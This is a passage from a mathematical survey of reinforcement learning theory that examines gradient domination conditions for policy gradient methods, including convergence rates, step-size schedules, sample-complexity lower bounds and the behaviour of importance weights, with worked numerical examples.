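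But this gap is for the regularized objective. Entropy is at most log|A| per step, where |A| is the number of actions, so the return of the regularized optimal policy can fall short of J* by up to τ·log|A|/(1−γ). With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 2.3, compared with a maximum possible return of 100 if rewards are at most 1. The bound can be loose. On the slot machine with τ = 0.1, it is 0.069, while the actual shortfall is about 0.00005.

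Agarwal and colleagues use a log barrier, which adds λ times the average of log π(a|s) over all states and actions. It is a harsher penalty than the entropy bonus, which is bounded, because it goes to minus infinity as any probability goes to zero. They show that if the gradient of the penalized objective has norm at most λ/(2|S||A|), every action with a positive advantage has probability at least 1/(2|A|), and the gap in the original return is at most 2λM/(1−γ). This gradient threshold can be very small. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with M = 10 and γ = 0.9, λ must be 0.0005, and with 100 states and four actions the guarantee applies only when the gradient norm is below about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

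Chen and colleagues extend the entropy result to continuous states and actions. Their policies are log-linear: the density of action a in state s, relative to a fixed reference distribution over actions, is proportional to exp(θ·g(s, a)) for a given vector of features g. They assume that these features can represent the regularized Q-function of every policy exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. Let θ_Q be the parameters that represent Q/τ for the current policy. Then

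∇J_τ(θ) = τ/(1−γ) · F(θ)(θ_Q − θ).

F(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, the average of (∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ over the states and actions the policy generates. It measures how strongly moving the parameters in each direction changes the action probabilities. The optimality gap is at most a constant times ‖θ_Q − θ‖², so the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition holds with a χ that scales as 1/λ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of F.

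That eigenvalue has no positive lower bound over all θ, but Chen and colleagues bound it along the path of exact gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small gradient steps. Gradient flow never lowers the regularized return, so if the entropy penalty goes to infinity whenever ‖θ‖ does, the path stays in a bounded region where the eigenvalue has a positive lower bound.

Whether the penalty keeps the parameters bounded depends on the features. The condition is that for every nonzero direction u, the set of actions that maximize u·g(s, a) has probability zero under the reference distribution. Trigonometric features satisfy this condition, but hat functions, the piecewise-linear functions of the finite-element method, do not. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1 with nodes at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the weights (−1, 1, 1, −1) give a function that equals its maximum on the whole middle third. Scaling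 these weights up drives the policy towards the uniform distribution on the middle third, and the penalty converges to log 3, so the parameters can go to infinity while the penalty stays bounded. The two outer hat functions vanish on the middle third, so F tends to zero in their directions and χ(θ) goes to infinity.

The condition is also incompatible with linear MDPs, a standard model in which the features generate the transition probabilities. In these models, some combination of the features equals 1 for every action, so all actions tie for its maximum. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for nonnegative features that sum to one, which exempts that combination from the condition. Bernstein polynomials satisfy the modified condition. Both versions assume exact gradients in continuous time, and their rates depend on the starting point.

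### Linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, the state s and the action a are vectors, the next state is As + Ba, and the cost of each step is sᵀWs + aᵀRa, with fixed positive definite matrices W and R. The policy is a linear controller a = θs. The return is minus the total cost, and the total cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize the system. Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that the return satisfies PL although it is not concave in θ.

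Bhandari and Russo explain the result by showing that linear controllers are closed under policy improvement. From any state s, a stable linear controller has a future cost of the form sᵀPs. The one-step problem is then a convex quadratic in the action, and its minimizer is linear in s, so improving a linear controller gives another linear controller. The requirement on the initial states used in training is also weaker than in the tabular case. They need some variance in every direction of the state space, but they need not resemble the states that the optimal controller visits.

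The constant is easy to work out when there is no discounting. The gradient of the cost is 2EΣ, where E = (R + BᵀPB)θ + BᵀPA measures how far θ is from its own improvement, and Σ is the sum over time of the average of sₜsₜᵀ. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is at most ‖Σ*‖·‖E‖²/λ_min(R), where Σ* is the same sum for the optimal controller and λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue. Σ is at least as large as its first term, Σ₀, which depends only on the starting states. Hence ‖E‖ ≤ ‖∇J‖/(2λ_min(Σ₀)), and PL holds for every stabilizing controller with

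χ = ‖Σ*‖ / (4 · λ_min(R) · λ_min(Σ₀)²).

In a system with one state variable, next state s + a, cost s² + a² and start s = 1, the controller a = −ks has total cost (1 + k²)/(2k − k²) for k between 0 and 2, and the best k is 0.618. The formula gives χ = 0.29, and the smallest valid value is about 0.10. Of the problems in this section, only this one has a constant that is both uniform and small. The cost goes to infinity at k = 0 and k = 2, so a finite smoothness constant L exists only on sets of controllers with bounded cost, and exact gradient steps must be short enough to stay inside such a set.

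Gradient domination can fail when one controller has to serve several systems. In domain randomization, roboticists train a policy on many simulated versions of a robot, often by minimizing the average cost. As the previous section showed, a sum of PL functions need not be PL. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, study linear controllers that use the last H states. Memory can be essential. For example, no fixed gain on the current state stabilizes both xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ and xₜ₊₁ = −1.1xₜ + uₜ, but uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁ does.

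In general, they obtain the inequality only with an additional term that depends on the controller. Exact domination, with ψ = 2 and no slack, holds when the systems are close to one another, the cost is no higher than at the start of the run, and the gradient is already short. The constant is

χ = (1 + q + q² + … + q^(H−1))², with q = √(32·H·J̄),

where J̄ is the largest optimal cost of any of the systems. For J̄ = 2, this gives χ = 1 at H = 1, about 150 at H = 2 and about 10¹⁰ at H = 5. In their own experiment, with ten pendulums whose masses and lengths lay anywhere between 0.5 and 5, the cost began to fall substantially only when H reached 5. The theory hardly accounts for that run. Fujinami and colleagues concede that the spread their theorem allows shrinks as H grows, although longer memory is what lets one controller handle a larger spread.

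Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, study the same average cost for controllers without memory. They prove a linear convergence rate by assuming gradient domination. Without that assumption, they prove only that a subsequence of the controllers converges to a stationary point.

### Fisher-non-degenerate policies

None of the cases so far covers a neural network. For general parametric policies, researchers usually assume that the policy class is Fisher-non-degenerate, meaning that every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F(θ) is at least some constant μ_F > 0 that doesn't depend on θ, so no change of parameters leaves the policy nearly unchanged.

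The condition rules out gradients that vanish because the parameters no longer affect the action probabilities, but it does not guarantee that the policy class can express the improvement indicated by the advantage function. Let w = (1−γ)F(θ)⁻¹∇J(θ). This w makes w·∇log π(a|s) the best least-squares fit to the advantage A(s, a) over the current policy's states and actions. The compatible approximation error ε_bias is a single upper bound, valid for every θ, on the mean squared error of this fit over the optimal policy's states and actions.

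Now apply the performance difference lemma, with E* for the average over the optimal policy's states and actions, and split the advantage into the fit and what the fit misses:

gap = 1/(1−γ) · E*[A − w·∇log π] + 1/(1−γ) · w·E*[∇log π].

The first term is at most √ε_bias/(1−γ), because a mean never exceeds the root of the mean square. If ‖∇log π‖ ≤ G, the second is at most G‖w‖/(1−γ), and ‖w‖ ≤ (1−γ)‖∇J‖/μ_F. Together,

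J* − J(θ) ≤ (G/μ_F)·‖∇J(θ)‖ + √ε_bias/(1−γ).

So ψ = 1, χ = G/μ_F and β = √ε_bias/(1−γ). Neither the number of states nor the mismatch coefficient appears in these constants, although 1/μ_F tends to grow with the number of parameters. The mismatch instead affects the slack β, because a fit that is accurate on the current policy's states can be poor on the optimal policy's states. The ratio between the two errors can be as large as the ratio between the visit frequencies. Accordingly, the mismatch coefficient multiplies the approximation error in the bound of Agarwal and colleagues for natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by F(θ)⁻¹.

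The slack can be large even on an easy problem, such as a one-step task with reward −(a − c)² and a Gaussian policy with mean θ and fixed standard deviation σ. The return is −(θ − c)² − σ², which satisfies PL with χ = 1/4, and the Fisher matrix is the scalar 1/σ², which never degenerates. With δ = θ − c, the gap is δ², and the best fit to the advantage leaves an error of σ² − (a − θ)². Under the best policy, the mean square of this error is 2σ⁴ + 4σ²δ² + δ⁴. Its root is larger than δ² at every θ, so the slack alone exceeds the gap and the bound would hold even without the gradient term. The slack is this large because the error is squared before averaging. Without squaring, the error averages −δ² under the best policy, which would tighten the bound. G is also a problem, because ∇log π = (a − θ)/σ² is unbounded unless both the actions and the means stay in a bounded set.

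ε_bias may be small for a large network, but this is hard to check because measuring ε_bias requires states and actions from an optimal policy.

Softmax policies are not Fisher-non-degenerate, because a policy that can approach a deterministic choice loses sensitivity to its parameters as it does so. On the slot machine, the Fisher matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 2p(1−p). The zero comes from the redundant parameter, but removing that parameter does not help, because 2p(1−p) also goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Lu and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on constrained problems that log-linear policies in general are not Fisher-non-degenerate.

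### Restricted classes and myopic gradients

Many applications restrict the policy, for example because a robot sees only part of the state or because several agents must each act on their own observations. The resulting policy classes are rarely closed under improvement, and they can have suboptimal local optima even if they contain an optimal policy. One example is the two-state problem of Bhandari and Russo from the first section, where the policy has one parameter, the probability θ of choosing "right" in both states. When θ is near zero, the improvement step chooses left in the left state and right in the right state, and no single θ can do both.

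DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, trace the failure to the gradient itself. When θ increases from 0 to a small h, a trajectory that goes right twice has probability of order h², so it drops out of the derivative at θ = 0. The gradient therefore measures only the effect of going right once and then returning left. With γ = 0.8, staying left forever costs 5. A single move right costs 2, the return costs 1.6 after discounting, and staying left from then on costs 3.2, for a total of 6.8. Going right therefore appears worse, although going right and staying there costs only 2.

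Their remedy is to draw one deterministic policy, "always left" or "always right", and keep it for k steps before drawing again. Going right from the left state then costs 2 + 6·0.8ᵏ, which is 5.84 for k = 2 and 5.07 for k = 3. Both values are still above 5, but trajectories that start in the right state gain more from staying, and at k = 3 the local optimum at θ = 0 disappears.

In general, DeWeese and Qu show that the k-step objective satisfies an approximate form of gradient domination. The objective's gap is at most 1 − γᵏ times the first-order gain towards the best deterministic policy in the class, plus a slack of 6γᵏc_max/(1−γ), where c_max bounds the cost per step. Every stationary point is then within 8γᵏc_max/(1−γ) of that policy's cost, in expectation over the drawn deterministic policies, and the bound has no mismatch coefficient. In the two-state example, this bound rules out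 θ = 0 only for k ≥ 14. The theorem requires the class to include every mixture of its deterministic policies, and the number of deterministic policies can be enormous. Estimating the k-step Q-function takes more work as k grows.

### Ordering instead of approximation

The Fisher route and approximate closure both leave an error that depends on how well the policy class approximates a target quantity. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this error does not reliably predict global convergence in one-state problems with log-linear policies that have fewer features than actions.

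In one example, four actions pay 9, 8, 7 and 6 and have the features (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The best linear fit to the rewards has an error of 14.2, which is useless as a bound on the suboptimality gap because that gap is never above 3. Yet softmax policy gradient converges to the best action from every starting point. Swapping the features of the second and third actions barely changes the error, to 14.3, but softmax policy gradient then converges from at least one starting point to the action that pays 8.

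The exchange changes whether the features can rank the actions. In the first example, the weights (−1, −1) give the scores 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are in the same order as the rewards. After the exchange, no weights rank the actions correctly. Mei and colleagues prove that exact softmax policy gradient converges to the best action from any starting point if some weights rank the actions correctly and each action's feature vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other action's. If the weights w rank the actions correctly, the component of θ along w never falls, because each update changes it by the step size times the covariance between the scores and the true rewards, and two quantities in the same order never have a negative covariance. The rest of the proof shows that the run cannot settle on a suboptimal action if this component never falls.

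Without the condition on inner products, softmax policy gradient can fail to converge to the best action even when the approximation error is zero. For example, if three actions pay 4, 2 and −2 and have features (0, −2), (−10, 4) and (0, 1), the weights (−1, −2) reproduce the rewards exactly. Policy gradient still fails from one starting point because the third feature vector has a larger inner product with the second than with itself.

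Natural policy gradient has a different convergence condition. For a bandit, it converges to the best action from every starting point if and only if the least-squares fit to the rewards ranks that action first. Swapping the features of the first and second actions in the original example violates this condition, but softmax policy gradient still succeeds. Gradient domination is a property of the return function alone, so it cannot determine which algorithms succeed on a restricted policy class.

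The ordering conditions give no value for χ, and for softmax policy gradient they give no convergence rate. In the first example, the plotted run of softmax policy gradient took 8.5 million updates, while natural policy gradient took 85. A linear program can check whether a suitable w exists, but it requires the true order of the rewards. The theorems cover single-state problems, and Mei and colleagues leave the extension to Markov decision processes open.

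## How gradient domination gives a guarantee for the final policy

The proof combines two inequalities. Smoothness guarantees that a gradient step raises the return by an amount that depends on the length of the gradient, and gradient domination guarantees that the gradient is long whenever the gap to the optimal return is large. Together they give a recursion for the gap, and solving it gives the convergence rate.

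### With exact gradients

For any θ and θ′, smoothness gives

J(θ′) ≥ J(θ) + ⟨∇J(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ − (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

A gradient step sets θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ), so the return rises by at least η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J(θ)‖². This guaranteed gain is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇J(θ)‖²/(2L). Let Δₖ be the gap after k such steps. Suppose gradient domination holds with ψ = 1 and no slack, so that the gradient's length is at least Δₖ/χ. Then

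Δₖ₊₁ ≤ Δₖ − Δₖ²/(2Lχ²).

Dividing by ΔₖΔₖ₊₁, and using the fact that Δₖ₊₁ is no larger than Δₖ, gives 1/Δₖ₊₁ ≥ 1/Δₖ + 1/(2Lχ²). The reciprocal of the gap grows by at least a fixed amount per step, so after K steps

Δ_K ≤ 2Lχ²/K.

With ψ = 2, the squared length of the gradient is at least Δₖ/χ, and the same substitution gives

Δₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2Lχ)) · Δₖ.

When ψ = 2, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap. For example, with L = 10, χ = 2 and a starting gap of 1, each step multiplies the gap by at most 0.975, so about 182 steps are enough to reach a gap of 0.01 and 273 to reach 0.001. With ψ = 1, the bound is 80/K, which takes 8,000 steps to reach 0.01 and 80,000 to reach 0.001. For exponents between 1 and 2, the bound shrinks like 1/K^(ψ/(2−ψ)), which is 1/K² at ψ = 4/3.

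These bounds hold for the last policy because an exact step of this size never lowers the return. The argument is nearly the same with slack β. While the gap Δₖ exceeds β, the gradient's norm is at least (Δₖ − β)/χ, so the excess Δₖ − β obeys the same recursion. Once the gap drops below β, it stays there. With ψ = 1, the guarantee becomes β + 2Lχ²/K.

On the slot machine, a run that starts at p = 0.5 has χ² ≤ 2 throughout and L = 5/2, so the gap after K updates is at most 10/K. The gap is therefore at most 0.01 after 1,000 updates, half as many as the general bandit bound of Mei and colleagues requires.

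### Why the gap can rise when gradients come from samples

Suppose arm 2 of the slot machine pays 0.5 instead of nothing. At p = 0.5 the gap is 0.25. With a step size of 0.4 and one pull per update, a pull of arm 1 lowers the gap to 0.201. A pull of arm 2 also earns a positive reward, so the update makes arm 2 more likely and the gap rises to 0.275. The gap falls to 0.238 on average, but the first update makes the policy worse in half of all runs.

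The gap can also rise on average near an optimum. For example, in a one-step task with reward −(a − c)² and a Gaussian policy with mean θ, the policy is the best in its class when θ = c. The true gradient is zero there, but the gradient estimate from a sampled action is almost never zero. Any nonzero update moves θ away from c and increases the gap.

The recursion has to account for this. Let g be the average of N single-trajectory estimates, so that its mean is ∇J(θₖ) and its variance is at most V/N. The expected squared length of g is then at most ‖∇J(θₖ)‖² + V/N. Putting this into the smoothness inequality, with η ≤ 1/L, gives an expected gain of at least

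(η/2)‖∇J(θₖ)‖² − LVη²/(2N).

The first term shrinks as the policy approaches the optimum, while the second stays the same size. Let rₖ be the expected gap after k updates minus the slack β. Gradient domination with ψ = 1 gives

rₖ₊₁ ≤ rₖ − (η/(2χ²)) · max(0, rₖ)² + LVη²/(2N).

This step also uses the fact that the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the expected gap can replace the random one.

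The two terms on the right cancel when rₖ equals

r̄ = χ√(LηV/N).

This is the noise floor, the level below which the recursion no longer guarantees progress. With L = 10, χ = 2, V = 1 and N = 1, a step size η of 1/L gives a floor of 2, which is useless for a run that starts with a gap of 1. A step size of 0.001 lowers the floor to 0.2. The floor grows with the square root of η, so halving it requires dividing the step size by four.

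### The last-iterate theorem

Montenegro and colleagues turn this recursion into a guarantee for the final policy. As long as the bound on rₖ is above r̄, its square is at least r̄ times the bound itself, so the quadratic term removes at least a fixed fraction ηr̄/(2χ²) per update. Unrolling the recursion then gives

r_K ≤ (1 − ηr̄/(2χ²))^K · r₀ + r̄.

Because the recursion contains an inequality, the proof requires that a smaller rₖ never give a larger bound on rₖ₊₁. This holds when η is at most χ²/r₀ and at most the cube root of Nχ²/(LV). Small targets require a step size below these limits anyway.

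To bring the expected gap below β + ε, make each of the two terms at most ε/2. The floor requires η = ε²N/(4χ²LV). With that step size the fraction removed per update is ε³N/(16χ⁴LV), so the number of trajectories is

NK = (16χ⁴LV/ε³) · log(2r₀/ε).

The printed theorem omits the 2 inside the logarithm, although the proof has it.

For L = 10, χ = 2, V = 1, r₀ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 13.6 billion trajectories. With one trajectory per update, the step size is 6 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.1 for exact gradients. The bound grows with the fourth power of the domination constant χ, so doubling χ multiplies it by 16. Lengthening the horizon by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has a larger effect, multiplying the product LV by 100,000 even if χ stays the same.

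The total number of trajectories does not depend on the batch size, because a batch ten times larger allows a step ten times larger, and so a tenth as many updates. This holds until the step size reaches 1/L, which in the example happens at 160,000 trajectories per update and about 85,000 updates. Up to a logarithm, the number of updates is then of order 1/ε, as with exact gradients, and each update uses a batch of order 1/ε², so the total is of order ε⁻³.

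With ψ = 2, the floor is proportional to η instead of √η, and the same calculation gives a total of (4χ²LV/ε) · log(2r₀/ε) trajectories, or about 85,000 in the example.

The guarantee holds for the policy after K updates and for every later one, so the exact stopping time does not matter. But it bounds only the gap averaged over runs. If that bound is exactly ε, Markov's inequality implies that at most one run in ten ends with a gap above 10ε, and the theorem gives nothing sharper for a single run. For a run that starts below the noise floor, the proof guarantees only that the expected gap stays below the floor, so fine-tuning a nearly optimal policy with too large a step may reduce its return.

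### Best iterate and last iterate at the same order

A simpler proof avoids the recursion for the gap. The one-step gains cannot add up to more than the starting gap, so the average squared gradient is at most 2r₀/(ηK) + LVη/N. By gradient domination, a small gradient then implies a small gap. This proof needs 8χ⁴r₀LV/ε⁴ trajectories, or 128 billion in the example, and its guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from the run. The recursion applies gradient domination at every update instead of once at the end, which reduces the number of trajectories by a factor of about 1/ε.

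Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2022), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, had already reached the order ε⁻³ this way, but only for the best iterate. Their condition is ε′ + ‖∇J(θ)‖ ≥ 2√μ · gap, which corresponds to ψ = 1, χ = 1/(2√μ) and slack χε′. For Fisher-non-degenerate policies, it gives the same χ and slack as the derivation in the previous section.

The theorem bounds the smallest of the expected gaps J* − E[J(θₜ)] over the updates t, where the expectation is over all possible runs. So at some update, the policy is good on average across runs. The theorem does not identify that update, and the ε⁻³ sample complexity does not include the trajectories needed to search for it. Montenegro and colleagues remove the need for these extra trajectories while keeping the ε⁻³ order.

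In exchange, Yuan and colleagues assume less about the noise. They require only that the expected squared length of the gradient estimate be at most

2A · gap + B‖∇J(θ)‖² + C

for some constants A, B and C, so the estimate may get noisier as the policy gets worse. Bounded variance is the special case A = 0, B = 1 and C = V/N. They also allow for trajectories cut off after a fixed number of steps, which bias the estimate slightly.

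When the slack ε′ is positive, they need on the order of 1/(ε′²ε) updates to bring the gap down to the order of ε + ε′. The step size only has to lower the noise floor to about the level of the slack, because a lower floor would not improve the guarantee much. In the last-iterate theorem, too, a target far below the slack adds little. If the slack is 0.1, a target of ε = 0.01 takes well over a thousand times as many trajectories as ε = 0.1 and improves the guaranteed gap only from 0.2 to 0.11.

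### Convergence along a single run

With a constant step size the floor never disappears, so the gap of an individual run need not go to zero. Weissmann and colleagues let the step size at update n shrink like n^(−a), with a between 1/2 and 1. The steps sum to infinity, so the run can travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, which limits the total effect of the noise. They multiply the gap by a power of n and apply the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, a classical result on random sequences that tend to decrease apart from summable noise. This gives a rate that holds with probability one.

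The gap after n updates shrinks faster than n^(−q) for every q below ψ/(4−ψ). The best choice of a is 2/(4−ψ), except when ψ = 2, where it is just below 1.

| ψ | Best step-size exponent a | Almost-sure rate, nearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | n^(−1/3) |
| 4/3 | 3/4 | n^(−1/2) |
| 2 | close to 1 | n^(−1) |

A rate of n^(−1/3) corresponds to ε⁻³ trajectories, the same order as in the last-iterate theorem. The rate depends strongly on the exponent a. For ψ = 1 the guaranteed rate is close to n^(−min(2a − 1, 1 − a)), so a = 0.9 gives only about n^(−0.1). Weissmann and colleagues prove the same rates for the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum to the updates, so their analysis shows no speed-up from momentum.

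The argument so far assumes gradient domination with no slack and a single constant for every θ. For softmax policies, such a constant exists only where the gap is below some threshold, and Weissmann and colleagues treat that case separately. If a run starts well inside that region and the sum of the squared step sizes is small enough, the run stays inside with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the gap shrinks at the rates in the table. For tabular softmax policies, the rate is nearly n^(−1/3) without an entropy bonus and nearly n^(−1) with one, for any batch size. With the bonus, the gap is measured from the regularized optimum.

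The starting region can be very small. In a softmax bandit whose two best arms give rewards of 1 and 0.99, a policy that nearly always pulls the second-best arm has a gap of about 0.01 and an almost vanishing gradient, so the region has to exclude it. The run must therefore start with a gap below 0.01, and for many purposes such a policy needs no further training. Making escape from the region less likely also requires smaller steps. The limit on the sum of squared steps is proportional to δ, so lowering the chance of escape from 10% to 0.1% makes every step ten times smaller.

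Weissmann and colleagues prove a companion theorem about local optima of analytic objectives. If a run starts near an isolated, bounded set of local optima and takes small steps, it probably stays there, whether those optima are good or bad, and its return converges to the value at that set.

### Choosing a step size without the constants

The step size in the last-iterate theorem depends on χ, L and V. An agent can estimate V from its own trajectories, and L has a formula for many policy classes, but χ usually depends on the optimal policy. Using half the true χ to set the step size makes the noise floor twice as high as intended, and using double makes the bound on the gap approach its floor eight times more slowly. In their experiments on simulated robots, Montenegro and colleagues set the step sizes with Adam, an adaptive method that the theorem does not cover.

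In the stochastic case, Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* that the step size of Yuan and colleagues for softmax bandits depends on the probability of the best arm. Setting it therefore requires already knowing which arm is best, which is what the algorithm is meant to find. Other published methods with faster rates require knowing the length of the true gradient or the mean reward of every arm.

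With exact gradients, a line search removes the problem. At each update the Armijo rule tries a large step η_max and keeps reducing it until

J(θ + η∇J(θ)) ≥ J(θ) + hη‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where h is a number between 0 and 1. Smoothness guarantees that the search accepts a step of at least 2(1−h)/L or η_max, whichever is smaller, up to the coarseness of the reductions. Every accepted step raises the return, so the last policy is still the best one. For h = 1/2 and η_max ≥ 1/L, the bound that Lu and colleagues prove is 2Lχ²/K, the same as for a constant step of 1/L, and the user does not need to know L.

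In practice the line search does much better than the constant step. For softmax tables the theoretical step is (1−γ)³/8, or 0.000125 at γ = 0.9. On three small decision problems, gradient ascent with this step made negligible progress, while the line search, with η_max = 10,000, was competitive with specialised methods that converge faster in theory. Much larger steps are safe near the optimum because the return of a softmax policy flattens out there. On the slot machine at p = 0.99, the curvature is about 0.02, less than a hundredth of the global bound of 5/2. Lu and colleagues also propose a line search on the logarithm of the gap, which exploits this flatness and converges linearly but requires knowing J*.

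A line search compares two returns, and sampled returns are too noisy for that. With L = 10 and χ = 2, one exact gradient step at an optimality gap of 0.01 is guaranteed to gain about 10⁻⁶. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, detecting that gain from independent samples would take more than a trillion trajectories.

For sampled gradients, Lu and colleagues instead shrink the step size exponentially, from η₀ at the start to about η₀/T at the end of a run of T updates. With T = 1,000,000, the step size halves roughly every 50,000 updates. Because the run passes through a range of step sizes, the user does not have to know which one suits the problem. The schedule depends only on T and η₀, and η₀ can be set to 1/L for softmax policies. The number of updates is of order ε⁻³, up to logarithms, as in Yuan and colleagues' result. A large χ still slows training, but the user no longer needs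 to know its value.

The theorem gives a best-iterate guarantee, which does not ensure that the final policy is good. It bounds the last expected gap only if every earlier expected gap was above ε. Otherwise, it guarantees only that at least one earlier expected gap was at most ε. This restriction arises because the proof replaces the squared gap r² with εr, which is a lower bound only when r ≥ ε. The proof could instead use 2εr − ε², which is a lower bound for every r because (r − ε)² is never negative. The recursion then gains an extra term that adds at most ε/2 to the final bound, and the result covers the last policy in every case. Using the same lower bound with r̄ in place of ε halves the factor 16 in the bound of Montenegro and colleagues.

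Lu and colleagues tested the schedule on ten-armed bandits over a million updates, with rewards from three families of distributions. It performed about as well as two methods that use the true mean rewards to set their steps. One of those has the better theoretical rate, but its step size is proportional to the square of the smallest difference between two arms' rewards. It did poorly when the differences were small, and with a difference of 0.01 its step is about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

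The exponential schedule has the opposite weakness, because its steps become so small late in the run that progress stops. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried restarting it, planning 5,000 updates for the first run and doubling the length with each restart. The restarted version was also competitive, but they leave its convergence rate to future work.

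## How many samples are needed

With ψ = 1, the last-iterate theorem uses on the order of ε⁻³ trajectories to bring the final policy's expected gap below ε plus the slack. For ε = 0.01, that came to 13.6 billion trajectories in the previous section's example. No algorithm can improve on the exponent 3 if it receives only a noisy gradient at each policy it tries. Algorithms that also use the other information in a trajectory need only about ε⁻² trajectories.

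### The limit for noisy gradients

Masiha and colleagues study algorithms that repeatedly choose parameters θ and receive a random vector with mean ∇J(θ) and variance at most V. The noise is independent across queries, and the algorithm observes nothing else, not even the return. They ask how many queries the best algorithm needs on the hardest objective that is L-smooth and satisfies gradient domination with constants χ and ψ. The gradient domination inequality has to hold only at points where the return is at least as high as at the starting point, because when ψ < 2 the only L-smooth functions that satisfy it everywhere are constant.

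For ψ < 2 and small ε, the number is at least of order

Lχ^(2/ψ) · ε^(−(2−ψ)/ψ) + LVχ^(4/ψ) · ε^(−(4−ψ)/ψ).

The first term remains even when the gradients are exact. Noise adds the second term, which dominates once ε falls below about χV^(ψ/2). At ψ = 1 the noise term is LVχ⁴/ε³, and the last-iterate theorem uses 16LVχ⁴/ε³ trajectories times a logarithm. These match up to the factor of 16 and the logarithm, so the fourth power of χ is not a weakness of the proof. However, the upper bound assumes that the run never leaves the region where gradient domination holds, and nobody has proved this for noisy gradient steps in general.

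The exponent of 1/ε falls to 2 at ψ = 4/3 and to 1 at ψ = 2, where the bound is LVχ²/ε. Strongly concave objectives, which also satisfy the PL condition, need only about Vχ/ε samples. That is smaller by a factor of Lχ, which is 20 when L = 10 and χ = 2, and the gap remains even if PL holds everywhere.

### A chain of hidden parameters

The hard objective has 2m parameters arranged in a chain. The gradient with respect to each parameter is zero until the previous one has moved far enough, so the algorithm must discover them in order. While it has discovered fewer than m, the undiscovered ones keep the gap above ε.

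The noise slows the discovery because the oracle, the source of the noisy gradients, returns the next parameter's derivative with only a small probability q at each query. When it does, it multiplies the derivative by 1/q, and otherwise it returns zero. The result is correct on average, but the algorithm needs about 1/q queries to discover one parameter and m/q to discover m of them. A smaller q makes the task harder but also increases the variance, which is about h²/q for a derivative of size h. Since the variance may not exceed V, q must be at least about h²/V.

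Two more conditions fix m and h. The undiscovered parameters contribute a gap of about mh², which must be at least ε. The chain satisfies PL with a constant proportional to m, and turning this into gradient domination with exponent ψ requires mh² to be at most about h^ψ. We therefore set mh² ≈ h^ψ ≈ ε. At ψ = 1, this gives h ≈ ε, m ≈ 1/ε and q ≈ ε²/V, so the algorithm needs m/q ≈ V/ε³ queries. For example, if ε = 0.01 and V = 1, then ignoring other constants, the chain has about 100 parameters to discover and the coin comes up heads about once in 10,000 queries, so the algorithm needs about a million queries.

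An algorithm might get around the bound by moving all the parameters at once. Masiha and colleagues prevent this by rotating the coordinate system at random, which conceals the directions of the hidden parameters. The bound therefore covers randomized algorithms that may query any point.

### Reusing a trajectory under another policy

The coin would be much less effective if the algorithm could see two points under the same flip. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a coupled oracle, which returns gradient estimates at two policies from shared randomness. The mean squared difference between the estimates must be at most a constant times the squared distance between the policies. The chain violates this condition for small ε, because a shared flip multiplies the difference between two hidden derivatives by 1/q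 with probability q, so its mean square grows by a factor of 1/q. That factor is 10,000 in the example and goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

Paczolay and colleagues prove that coupling the estimates reduces the number of samples needed for an easier goal, finding a policy whose gradient norm is below ε. At best, that number grows as ε⁻⁴ with single estimates and as ε⁻³ with coupled ones. Their lower bounds assume that the learner cannot see states or actions and that rewards can depend directly on the policy parameters, so the bounds do not strictly apply to an agent that observes its own trajectories.

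Such an agent can produce coupled estimates itself. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, so they cancel when we divide a trajectory's probability under θ by its probability under θ′:

ω = ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_θ′(aₜ|sₜ).

The agent knows every factor in this ratio, called an importance weight. If it runs θ′ and multiplies the GPOMDP estimate for θ by ω, it gets an unbiased estimate of ∇J(θ).

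On the slot machine, an exact update with step size 0.4 raises p from 0.20 to 0.22. To estimate how much the gradient changed, the agent could pull once with each policy and subtract the two estimates, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45 in each coordinate. If it instead uses one pull for both estimates, with suitable weights, the standard deviation is 0.024. Halving the step size would roughly halve the 0.024 and leave the 0.45 almost unchanged.

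### When importance weights explode

Importance weights are reliable only if the sampling and target policies are close. Paczolay and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian policy that learns its standard deviation in a one-step task. If the sampling policy has standard deviation 1, the variance of the weights is 0.11 when the target policy's standard deviation is 1.2, 2.6 when it is 1.4, and infinite when it is √2 or more.

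Long trajectories make this worse because the weights multiply. For the target with standard deviation 1.2, the mean square of the weight is 1.11 after one step and about 47,000 after 100 steps. If the standard deviation changed by only 1%, the mean square would be 1.02 after 100 steps.

Most earlier analyses avoided this problem by assuming that a constant W bounds the variance of the importance weights for every pair of policies. No such constant exists even for the slot machine. If the sampling policy pulls arm 1 with probability 0.001 and the target policy pulls it with probability 0.5, the variance is about 249, and it grows without limit as the sampling probability goes to zero.

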